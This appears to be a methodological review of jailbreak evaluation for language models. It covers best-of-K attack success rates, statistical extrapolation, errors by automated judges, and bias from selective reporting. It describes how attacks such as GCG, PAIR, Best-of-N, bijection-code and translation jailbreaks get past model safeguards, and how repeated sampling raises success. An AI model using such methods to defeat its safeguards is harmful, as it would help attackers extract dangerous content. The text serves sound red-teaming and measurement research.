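Most attacks that optimise a prompt use almost all their compute on the search and then take a single response at temperature 0. In GCG, generating that response accounts for less than 0.01% of the FLOPs. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and three other attacks on the first 100 HarmBench requests against four open-weight models. They saved the prompt from every step and sampled many responses to each at temperature 0.7, which let them work out what an attacker would have achieved by stopping the search earlier and sampling more.

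Shifting computation towards sampling raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 37 percentage points for the same number of FLOPs, or reached the same ASR with up to 100 times fewer FLOPs. These are the largest gains across attacks and models, not typical ones. The models' safety ranking could also change, so evaluating one response at temperature 0 can mislead a developer about which model is more robust and by how much.

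Comparing many responses with one is legitimate here because both attackers have the same budget and goal. The estimand is the chance that an attacker with B FLOPs gets at least one harmful response, and taking a single response is a poor way to use that budget. The comparison assumes that the judge is right about the one response it scores highest, and that the attacker is limited by FLOPs. He et al. object to the second assumption for commercial models, since two attacks with equal FLOPs can send very different numbers of suspicious requests to the provider. FLOP budgets and request budgets suit different attackers, so a study has to specify which it uses.

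### Predicting the success rate at large budgets

Testing 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers would like to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method estimates each request's success rate p from a small sample, then calculates the chance of at least one success in K attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. This fails on the hardest requests because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero, which makes the prediction zero for any K, although the true rate might be 0.5%.

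Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how the success probabilities are distributed across requests. Their method, SABER, assumes that they follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It also assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. For large K, the best-of-K ASR is then approximately

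1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × K^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, for example, has a one-shot ASR of 20%, like the uniform and all-or-nothing models above. Its best-of-50 ASR is about 61%, between theirs.

The share of requests that still resist shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), so a larger α means that extra attempts pay off faster. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.) Researchers estimate α and β from the number of successes on each request. If they have made n attempts at every request, they can start from the ASR they observed at n and use only α to extend it:

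predicted ASR at K = 1 − (1 − observed ASR at n) × (n/K)^α.

Feng and colleagues applied this to two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One uses a model trained to write adversarial suffixes and has a fitted α of 0.16. The other makes random changes to the letters of the request and has a fitted α of 0.37. With ten times as many attempts, the suffix attack would still fail on about 69% of the requests it had failed on before, while the random changes would still fail on only 43% of theirs. The suffix attack has the higher one-shot ASR, but the random changes overtake it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts they succeed on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffix attack.

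To test SABER's predictions, Feng and colleagues sampled 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, for 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. They then predicted the best-of-1,000 ASR from 100 attempts per request. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%, and it predicted too low more often than too high.

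Predicting how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR is harder, because small errors in α have a large effect on the result. In three examples with a target ASR of 95%, the method predicted 466 attempts when the true number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

The Beta assumption is the method's weak point. It passed Feng and colleagues' statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations, but in the other three, unusually many requests seemed to succeed almost always or almost never. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to a different attack and also found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and that a single Beta distribution did not fit.

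The assumption also implies that every request eventually succeeds if the attacker keeps trying. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which a fraction π of requests is unbreakable, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π. But a request that failed 100 times could be unbreakable or have a success rate of one in 10,000, and 100 attempts are too few to distinguish the two. Predictions further beyond the data depend more on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero.

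The paper's simplest confidence interval is too narrow for claims about other requests. It accounts for error in α but not for error in the observed ASR at n, which can easily be several percentage points with 159 requests. Testing more requests reduces both errors. In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 responses, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten responses to each of 1,000 requests.

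### When best-of-K is the right quantity

Nothing so far makes best-of-K ASR a worse measure than one-shot ASR. Feng and colleagues argue that it is better, because real attackers can automate thousands of attempts and need only one to work. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues argue similarly that even improbable responses turn up in large deployments. On this view, one-shot ASR understates the danger, and a developer who reports a 1% one-shot ASR tells the public little about what a persistent attacker could extract.

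Counting an attack as successful if any of K attempts works is correct for an attacker with one goal and unlimited patience. But a best-of-392 attack success rate (ASR) still shouldn't be compared with a one-shot ASR, since the other attack's users could retry as well. Researchers also need to justify their choice of K. A thousand attempts is realistic against a downloaded model, but a provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may limit an attacker to far fewer.

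Best-of-K also assumes that the attacker can recognise the successful response. An attacker who asks for malware can run each answer to see whether it works, but one who asks for a chemical procedure and lacks the expertise to write it may be unable to pick the correct answer out of 392 plausible ones. In the rerun of generation exploitation, letting a separate model choose the response lowered the ASR only modestly compared with letting the judge choose. But Huang and colleagues had trained that model in the same way as the judge, so the result shows that two similar classifiers agree, and an attacker might do worse.

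Other questions call for the one-shot ASR, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when each user asks once. It also determines the risk when attempts are spread over many requests. Feng and colleagues show that if N attempts each target a randomly chosen request, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ, where a is the one-shot ASR. The uniform and all-or-nothing models are therefore equally risky under such attempts, and either would almost certainly give at least one harmful answer in 50 of them. The models differ only when an attacker repeats the same request. The uniform model will eventually answer any request, while the all-or-nothing model will never answer four out of five, however long the attacker persists.

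## How the choice of judge changes the result

An attack success rate depends on the judge that labels the responses, however many prompts and attempts a study uses. If the judge labels a failed attack as a success or misses a successful one, the rate can be wrong, and allowing more attempts can increase the error.

### What each kind of judge counts as a success

A keyword rule needs the least compute of any judge. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used one in *PandaGuard*, a test of 49 models. Their rule counts a jailbreak as failed if the response opens with one of 30 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and as successful otherwise. The list includes "Hello!", so the rule would miss a harmful answer that opens with that word.

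HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained on labelled examples, reads the request and the response and predicts whether the response carries out the requested behaviour. Some studies instead use moderation filters, which detect toxic language. These work badly as judges because they can flag a response that insults a different group from the one requested and miss instructions for fraud that contain no toxic language.

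When the judge is a prompted language model, its written instructions vary from study to study. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single yes-or-no verdict. Shen and colleagues ask for a rating from 1 to 10 and count only a 10 as a success. JailbreakRadar, the study of 17 jailbreaks, uses a more lenient judge. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), a response can count as a success by expressing willingness to help, provided it is relevant and does more than repeat the prompt.

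Studies usually test other judges against human judges, who also need a definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) counts a response as a success if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work in practice. *JADES* (Chu, Li et al., 2025) counts a response as a success only if it helps the attacker, so a recipe with the wrong materials fails. Two judges using different definitions can therefore disagree without either making a mistake, and a study has to define success before anyone can measure a judge's accuracy.

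Shen and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.07 to 0.13 between the keyword rule and three language-model judges. Different definitions of a successful jailbreak can alone produce values this low. Suppose the keyword rule passes 40% of responses and a language model gives the top rating to 5%. Even if all of that 5% also pass the keyword rule, kappa is only 0.15. The three language models agreed moderately with one another, but GPT-4o was stricter than Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 with the same instructions.

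### The complaint about empty jailbreaks

Many early jailbreak papers treated any response without a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) objected that such responses often contain nothing an attacker could use. They tried to reproduce a published ASR of 43% for an attack on GPT-4 that translates requests into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had printed the beginning of a response that appeared to give instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues ran the attack, the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

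Their own judge, StrongREJECT, gives each response a score for usefulness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are ratings of how specific and how convincing the response is, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a response that complies but is neither specific nor convincing.

Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 responses that four models gave to 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword rule's average score was 0.48 above the human average, while the average for OpenAI's moderation filter was 0.16 below it. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both within about 0.02 of the human average.

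Souly and colleagues explain the keyword rule's error by showing that jailbreaks that suppress refusals also tend to make the answers worse. They sent jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model with no safety training and so no refusals to suppress. The attacks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on harmless general knowledge questions.

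The keyword rule's mistakes are therefore more common for some attacks than for others. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a similar translation attack had an average ASR of 96% under the keyword rule and 2.7% under a language model following StrongREJECT's criteria. This change of judge moved the attack from first to last among the eight tested.

### How judge errors change the expected rate

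Let α be the true success rate, the one an ideal judge would report. A real judge catches a share TPR (its true positive rate) of the true successes, which adds TPR·α to the reported rate. It also wrongly flags a share FPR (its false positive rate) of the failures, which adds FPR·(1 − α). With one response per prompt, the expected ASR is

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the expected ASR is 46% for model A and 60% for model B. These figures imply the following error rates:

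| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The judge misses more of the successful jailbreaks against model A and flags more of the failed ones against model B. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, because accuracy weights both kinds of error equally. A larger sample makes a false finding more likely. With about 200 prompts per model, researchers would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two equally vulnerable models.

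Chouldechova and colleagues also cite real cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Huang and colleagues, who introduced generation exploitation, found that their judge flagged responses consisting only of the special tokens for an unknown word or the end of a text, and they removed those responses before calculating the ASR.

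An imperfect judge shrinks the measured gap between two attacks even if its error rates are the same for every model and attack. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, so the judge in the example would reduce a gap of 10 points to 6. Detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 60% takes about 390 prompts per attack with a perfect judge and more than 1,000 with this one.

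For well-defended models, false positives can account for most of the reported successes. If 1% of attacks actually succeed, a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% gives an expected attack success rate (ASR) of about 5.9%, and about 85% of those reported successes are false. Even if the developer improves the model until no attacks succeed, the expected ASR will still be 5% if the judge's false positive rate stays the same.

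### Correcting the rate

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50, and for model B it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50, so the false difference disappears. The correction is impossible if TPR equals FPR, because the judge's labels then carry no information. In small samples, the correction can also give a negative rate.

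The corrected estimate is less precise than the original. Dividing by TPR − FPR also divides the standard error, so for model A with 100 prompts, the 95% margin grows from about ±10 points to ±16. Even this assumes that researchers know the error rates exactly, when in practice they have to estimate them from responses that people have labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

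[ Var(ASR) + α²·Var(TPR) + (1 − α)²·Var(FPR) ] / (TPR − FPR)².

Suppose people have labelled 100 responses from model A, and half of them are true successes. The margin rises to about ±21 points. Testing more prompts without labelling more responses could not bring it below about ±13. If the 100 responses are a random sample from the study, the researchers would get a smaller margin, ±10, by ignoring the judge and reporting the human labels.

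Researchers also need separate error rates for each model. Averaging the rates for A and B would give a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. Using those averages for both models would produce "corrected" ASRs of 38% and 62%, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. The same problem arises with attacks, so a study of eight attacks on three models needs 24 sets of human labels. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 for five ratings on each of 1,361 responses, or less than $2 per response. At that price, 100 responses for each of the 24 combinations would cost about $4,400.

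### How false positives accumulate

The formula for expected ASR covers one response per prompt. With a best-of-K ASR, the judge has K chances to make a mistake on each prompt. If all K responses are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − FPR)ᴷ.

A judge with a false positive rate of 1% has about a 63% chance of marking at least one of 100 harmless responses as harmful, if its errors are independent. A model that never produced a harmful answer would therefore have a best-of-100 attack success rate of about 63%.

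| Judge's FPR | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Missed successes matter less as K grows. A judge that catches only half of all harmful responses will still flag at least one of five harmful responses about 97% of the time. False positives matter more as K grows, so a best-of-K ASR tends to be too high.

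A judge's errors are rarely independent. If a model gives nearly the same refusal 100 times, the judge will probably label all 100 correctly. False positives come mainly from odd or ambiguous responses, so they are more common for attacks that produce varied or garbled text.

Testing a judge well enough for large K takes many labels. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 independent responses, the FPR must be below about 0.05%. By the calculation behind the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require the judge to classify about 5,800 harmless responses without a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the whole procedure instead, including the step that selects a response. People would check the final result for each request, which takes far fewer labels.

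### How accurate the judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Gao reports precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly successful, and recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. These figures imply that the judges would report very different ASRs for the same responses:

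| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| People | – | – | 45% | – |

Gao concludes that researchers should prefer a trained classifier to a prompted language model. But the comparison favours the classifier because the responses come from the validation set built for it. The three language models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. The results show that a convenient judge can miss most successful jailbreaks, but how well a large model with careful instructions would do remains unknown.

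The last column of Gao's results shows the effect of a popular correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. Gao and Schwinn et al. both recommend it. The correction removes false positives but leaves out every success the judge missed, so the result always equals TPR·α. The corrected rate is close to the human rate for HarmBench's classifier, which misses very little, but the correction barely changes Qwen2.5-7B's 8%. Gao acknowledges that it does not fix low recall.

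JADES, the judge that Chu, Li and colleagues propose, splits a request into as many as five weighted sub-questions. It finds the sentences in the response that address each one, scores them from 0 to 1, and adds up the weighted scores. A total above 0.25 counts as a successful jailbreak. In one example, a response to a request about bombs looked like a full answer but listed baking ingredients and gave vague assembly steps. It scored 0.11, so JADES counted the jailbreak as a failure.

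Chu, Li and colleagues used JADES to re-evaluate five attacks on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. For LLM-Adaptive on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ASR fell from 93% under JailbreakBench's own judge to 69% under JADES. On GPT-4, it fell only from 78% to 72%. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore looked 15 points more vulnerable than GPT-4 under JailbreakBench's judge, but the two were nearly level under JADES.

The lower rate of 69% still includes partial successes. JADES rated 55% of the responses partially successful and 14% fully successful, so a study that required a complete answer would report 14%. Which rate is appropriate depends on whether a partial answer would help the kind of attacker being studied, and no statistical correction can settle that.

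JADES agreed with human labels on 98.5% of 400 test responses, but Chu, Li and colleagues built both the judge and the test set. Mu independently ran six judges on the same responses, and JADES had the highest agreement at 92.3%, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier. Mu used a different underlying model for JADES and ran it at temperature 1 instead of 0, so the drop does not show that the original figure was wrong.

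The underlying model can matter a great deal, and a newer or more capable one is not necessarily a better judge. When Chu, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 for every step except writing the sub-questions, the verdicts matched only 61% of the time, because GPT-4.1 often refused to process the harmful text.

Chu, Li and colleagues report "false positive rates" of 11% to 13% for three older judges, but these are shares of all 400 responses. Only 145 of those responses were failures, and the judges wrongly flagged 31% to 36% of them as successes. Using 11% in the correction formula would therefore remove too few false successes.

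A judge can also produce nearly the right ASR while misclassifying many responses. In Mu's test on a second set of 330 responses, JailbreakBench's judge had 65% precision. By the other figures Mu reports, it flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. Its ASR was still 26%, close to the human figure of 22%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. They would not cancel for an attack with a different true success rate, so a matching ASR is weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

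### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

Schwinn and colleagues are much more critical of judges than Mu or Gao. They conclude that judges do barely better than chance when scoring adversarial attacks. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks included Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search. People labelled 6,642 of the responses, and four judges averaged about 57% accuracy on a subset of 2,746.

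HarmBench's classifier, one of the four, was 90% accurate in Gao's test and 88% accurate in Mu's. Schwinn and colleagues found accuracies as low as 45% when the classifier judged Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests.

Much of the difference comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. A fifth judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, first screened everything the attacks produced, and people labelled only the responses it had flagged. This saved money, since most attempts end in an obvious failure. But the fifth judge had therefore already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the test, and the test left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. For example, a judge that correctly labels 99% of 800 plain refusals and 57% of 200 difficult responses would be 91% accurate overall.

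The subset of 2,746 also contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Balancing is a sensible way to test whether a judge can tell the two apart, because a judge that gave every response the same label would score 50%. But accuracy on a balanced set does not carry over to a study in which successes are rarer or more common. The 57% implies that TPR − FPR is only about 0.14 on these difficult responses. Correcting an ASR with error rates like these would multiply its standard error by about seven.

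The paper reports that the full set has 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but these counts imply the reverse percentages. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also states that responses became less common at each level from 1 (least harmful) to 5. Levels 3 to 5 count as harmful, so they cannot make up 78% of the set.

On those counts, only about one in five responses that StrongREJECT flagged was harmful. This is compatible with its good results elsewhere, because precision depends on how common harmful responses are. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 99% if half the responses are harmful, but only 8% if one in 1,000 is. Harmful responses are similarly rare when an attack makes thousands of mostly unsuccessful attempts.

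In the case that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of all the attacks before correction and the lowest after they multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. The new ranking is doubtful because the correction leaves out successes that the judge missed. These may be more common for some attacks than for others, and nobody labelled the unflagged responses to find out how many there were.

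The correction also treats each request as if it had a single flagged response, while Best-of-N may produce many. If one flagged response in five is a real success, a request with one flagged response has a 20% chance of a real success, but a request with ten has an 89% chance, assuming independence. Schwinn and colleagues advise collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason. Their corrected ASR describes an attacker who stops at the first flagged response, so it understates the success of an attacker who can recognise a useless answer and keep going.

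The labels show that one flagged response from Best-of-N is poor evidence of a jailbreak, but not that Best-of-N is the weakest attack or that judges perform close to chance across all the responses in an ordinary study.

### Human labels, separate judges and ensembles

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the responses for each model and attack. This should include responses the judge rejected, or researchers will not learn how many successes it missed. If a sample of 50 rejected responses contains no real successes, up to 5.8% of all rejected responses could still be misses. When the judge rejects 95% of responses, counting those misses could raise the ASR by more than 5 percentage points.

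A slice also allows a simpler correction than the one based on TPR and FPR. Researchers take the judge's ASR for the whole study and add the average difference in the slice (human label minus judge label). With 1,000 responses, 100 human labels and a true rate near 50%, the 95% margin is about ±5 points if the judge is right 95% of the time, compared with ±10 from the human labels alone. If the judge is right only 80% of the time, the margin is about ±9, barely better than using the human labels alone. Human labels contain errors too. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 labels from hired workers and disagreed with 5% of the labels about whether the response was harmful.

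Many attacks use a judge during the search to decide which prompts to refine or when to stop. If the same judge then scores the final responses, its mistakes affect the result twice, because the attack has already selected responses that this judge scores highly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend a separate final judge. If the second judge has a false positive rate of 5% and makes independent mistakes, it will accept only one in 20 of the false successes that the search selected, whereas a second judge that makes the same mistakes as the first would accept all of them.

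Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows that using the same model to guide an attack and judge its success does not always produce a higher ASR. Qwen3-30B did both for PAIR, but PAIR's average ASR was 21% under that judge and 46% under a trained classifier. Nguyen and colleagues did not set out to test the effect of sharing a model, so other differences between the judges may have hidden it.

Combining several judges also works only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach about 90% by majority vote. If they all fail on the same responses, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges' average scores did not clearly track human ratings, and that the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong. When every other judge was wrong about a response, the remaining judge's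 accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 54% to 17%. The way they selected responses probably exaggerates this overlap, since StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless response as harmful, but agreement among judges still can't replace human labels.

Schwinn and colleagues also propose avoiding requests that are hard to judge. They kept the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Because they chose the requests and measured the improvement with the same labels, the gain on new responses will probably be smaller. The filter also changes what the ASR estimates. If judges recognise explicit violence more easily than subtle propaganda, as Schwinn and colleagues suggest they might, an ASR from the filtered list would mostly describe a model's resistance to requests for violence.

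## Configuration choices and selective reporting

Besides choosing a judge, a research team decides how to write the attack's code, which settings to use and which models to test. Each of these choices can change the attack success rate (ASR). If the team tries several options and reports the one with the highest ASR, the published figure will usually be too high, even if every option was defensible.

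### Choices that look technical

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient-based attack, on Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the surrounding code. The versions differed in the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer), the token filter (which tokens GCG may use in its attack text) and the number format (the precision of stored values). All were reasonable ways to run the same attack, but their ASRs ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system message lowered the ASR to 47%.

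On Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate was 63% or 91% depending on how a whitespace token was treated. Readers cannot see whitespace in a printed prompt, and few authors would think to mention it.

A study that runs two attacks on the same 100 prompts can reliably detect a gap of about 15 points, and the 14-point range for GCG is almost that large. A team that takes its baseline from one code base and writes its own attack in another may be measuring the difference between the code bases. Removing the system message also changes the target model, so a paper that names only "Llama 3.1 8B" does not fully identify the target it tested.

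Shared software makes comparisons between papers more consistent, although a bug in it would affect every paper that used it. Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) call the existing implementations fragmented and often buggy, and offer a toolbox with twelve attacks and seven datasets.

### One attack at many settings

Attacks also have settings of their own. Maple and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 HarmBench prompts. PAIR comes with three instruction templates for the language model that rewrites the request, one each for role play, logical argument and appeal to authority. After three rounds of rewriting, the templates had ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69% on Mistral 7B. A paper could accurately report any of these as PAIR's success rate.

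Maple and colleagues propose two metrics to accompany the best ASR. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) describes how far the best setting lies above the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

VSM is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeds. In one example, one attack has a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and another has a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. The second attack has a higher average ASR across settings, 40% compared with 16%, even though the first looks stronger by best ASR.

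For PAIR on Mistral 7B, the mean ASR across nine settings (three templates, each with one, two or three rounds) was 39.7%, and the VSM was 0.425. Most of that VSM comes from varying the number of rounds, which is a difference in budget. With three rounds throughout, the mean ASR is 59% and the VSM only 0.14. Union Coverage was 88%, and Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates break different prompts. But using three templates also means making three attempts, and running the best template three times might have broken as many prompts. If the templates' successes after three rounds were independent, about 93% of prompts would fall to at least one template, so the observed 88% doesn't suggest that the templates complement one another unusually well.

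The second attack they tested, bijection learning, teaches the target model a letter-substitution code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They tried 36 settings, varying the number of examples and the number of letters the code leaves unchanged. On Mistral 7B, the best setting had an ASR of 81%, the mean was 16%, and each prompt succeeded under at least one setting.

The best setting, with an ASR of 81%, left all 26 letters unchanged. By the paper's own definition it used no code, so its ASR is little evidence of how well codes get past a model's safeguards. Among the 30 settings that changed some letters, the best ASR was 28% and the mean was 6%. The pattern was the same for the other two target models, where the best ASRs were 52% without a code and 4% with one, and 17% without a code and 8% with one. Maple and colleagues do not discuss this, but readers can see it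 because the paper reports the result for every setting, as it urges others to do, and not just the best ASR.

Both metrics depend on which settings the researchers include. Adding weak settings raises VSM, and adding any setting either raises Union Coverage or leaves it unchanged. Maple and colleagues therefore ask authors to list the settings they tested and the ASR for each. They argue that this takes little extra work, because authors who report a best setting have usually run the others already.

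The main objection is that a real attacker would also use the best setting. Maple and colleagues accept this and want to keep the best ASR alongside the other figures, but they reply that it leaves out information. The best ASR can also misestimate the best setting's own success rate, because which setting scores highest depends partly on chance.

### How picking the best score creates bias

Suppose that ten configurations of an attack are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and that a team tests each on its own set of 50 prompts. Every ASR has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, so the best configuration will have an expected ASR of

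50 + 1.54 × 7.1 ≈ 61%.

No configuration is better than 50%. A single one has a 10% chance of scoring at least 60%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 66%. The expected best score depends on the number of configurations and the number of prompts:

| Equally good configurations | 50 prompts each | 100 prompts each | 400 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 53% | 51% |
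| 5 | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| 10 | 61% | 58% | 54% |
| 20 | 63% | 59% | 55% |

Testing more prompts reduces the bias but does not make the comparison with another attack fair. If a team tries ten configurations of its new attack and one of an equally good older attack, the new attack will have the highest score ten times out of eleven, ignoring ties. This is true for any number of prompts, although the false lead gets smaller as the number grows. A team developing a defence has the opposite bias because it favours the lowest score, which would be about 39% for ten equally good configurations tested on 50 prompts.

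Most teams test all their configurations on the same prompts. This reduces the bias from reporting the best one, because the difficulty of the prompt list cancels out when configurations are compared. If the scores of any two configurations have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). When two configurations with 50% success rates give different results on 30% of prompts, ρ is 0.4, and the expected best of ten falls from 61% to 58%. When they differ on only 10% of prompts, it falls to 55%. An unusually easy or hard prompt list still affects the estimate, but as ordinary sampling error.

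Using the same prompts for every configuration reduces the bias only if some prompts are harder than others. If every response had a 50% chance of success regardless of the prompt, the configurations' scores would be unrelated and the bias would stay at 11 points. The bias is also smaller when the configurations differ in effectiveness, because the highest-scoring one is then usually the most effective.

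Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this bias in their own software, which searches for the best model for a table of data. The software had beaten two established competitors on 57% of 513 datasets. Zhang and Zhao then found that it chose its model using the test data, while the competitors used the test data only once. A standard formula predicted that this would inflate accuracy by up to 1.30 points, but the measured inflation was 0.27 points. The inflation was smaller than predicted mainly because the software scored all its candidate models on the same test rows. The formula also overstates the highest of about 40 scores by roughly a quarter.

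When Zhang and Zhao reran 143 of the datasets under fair conditions, their program's share of wins fell from 59% to 34%, and it was no longer significantly better than either competitor. Choosing on the test data accounted for 4.8 points of the drop. This was measured on 104 datasets, and the choice changed the outcome on five of them. Most of the rest came from unequal computing time, since the program had run for a median of 120 seconds despite a nominal limit of 60.

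Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied the same bias when outsiders cannot see how many versions a developer tried. Their reference case is Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. Because variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, 27 of them require the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones in Yang and Chen's scenarios. The correction often made no difference, because 391 of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it on one leaderboard lacked statistical support even before any correction for selection. Jailbreak comparisons with 50 or 100 prompts may also show gaps too small to establish a ranking, even when a team tried only one configuration.

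A team can remove the bias by choosing the configuration on one set of prompts and scoring it on another, as HarmBench's separate development and test sets allow. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, go further by splitting the evaluation data repeatedly and averaging the held-out scores, so that the result depends less on any single split. They point out that the highest score on the development data shows only which candidate did best on those items, but users want to know how well the chosen candidate will do on new ones.

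Significance tests have the same problem as scores. At the 5% threshold, ten independent tests of attacks that are no better or worse than their baselines have a

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

chance of giving at least one false positive. If only results in favour of the new attack count, the chance is 22%. Tests that share a baseline are not independent. When a team compares ten configurations with one run of the old attack, each on its own prompts, the chance of a false positive in either direction is about 29%. Dividing the threshold by ten keeps the overall chance at or below 5% in both cases, but readers can make this correction only if they know that there were ten tests.

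### Forking paths

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated the effect of four flexible choices on the false positive rate. Each choice alone raised the rate to between 8% and 13%, but all four together raised it to 61%, because every new option multiplied the number of analyses the researcher could try.

A team running a jailbreak study has comparable options. It can add prompts after seeing the first results, drop a target model, switch judges, or either count garbled responses as failures or exclude them. Choosing between two ways to analyse the same data, as in the psychological cases, affects only the estimate, but changing the judge or the target model also changes the estimand. The team may then report a correct answer to a question it chose because the answer was favourable.

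Simmons and colleagues modelled a researcher who tries several analyses and keeps one that works. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that the problem arises even if the researcher runs only one analysis and doesn't intend to cheat. They called it the garden of forking paths. The researcher makes a sensible decision after looking at the data, but different data would have led to a different decision that seemed equally sensible. The p-value is calculated as if the analysis would have been the same whatever the data showed.

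Debugging can bias results even when each correction is right and nobody is dishonest. Suppose a team expects its new attack to succeed about 70% of the time and gets 45%. The team looks for a mistake, finds that the chat template was wrong, fixes it and gets 65%. Had the first result been 75%, the team would not have looked for a mistake and would have missed any error that made the attack seem too strong. Over many studies, teams will remove more of the errors that lower their results than of the errors that raise them.

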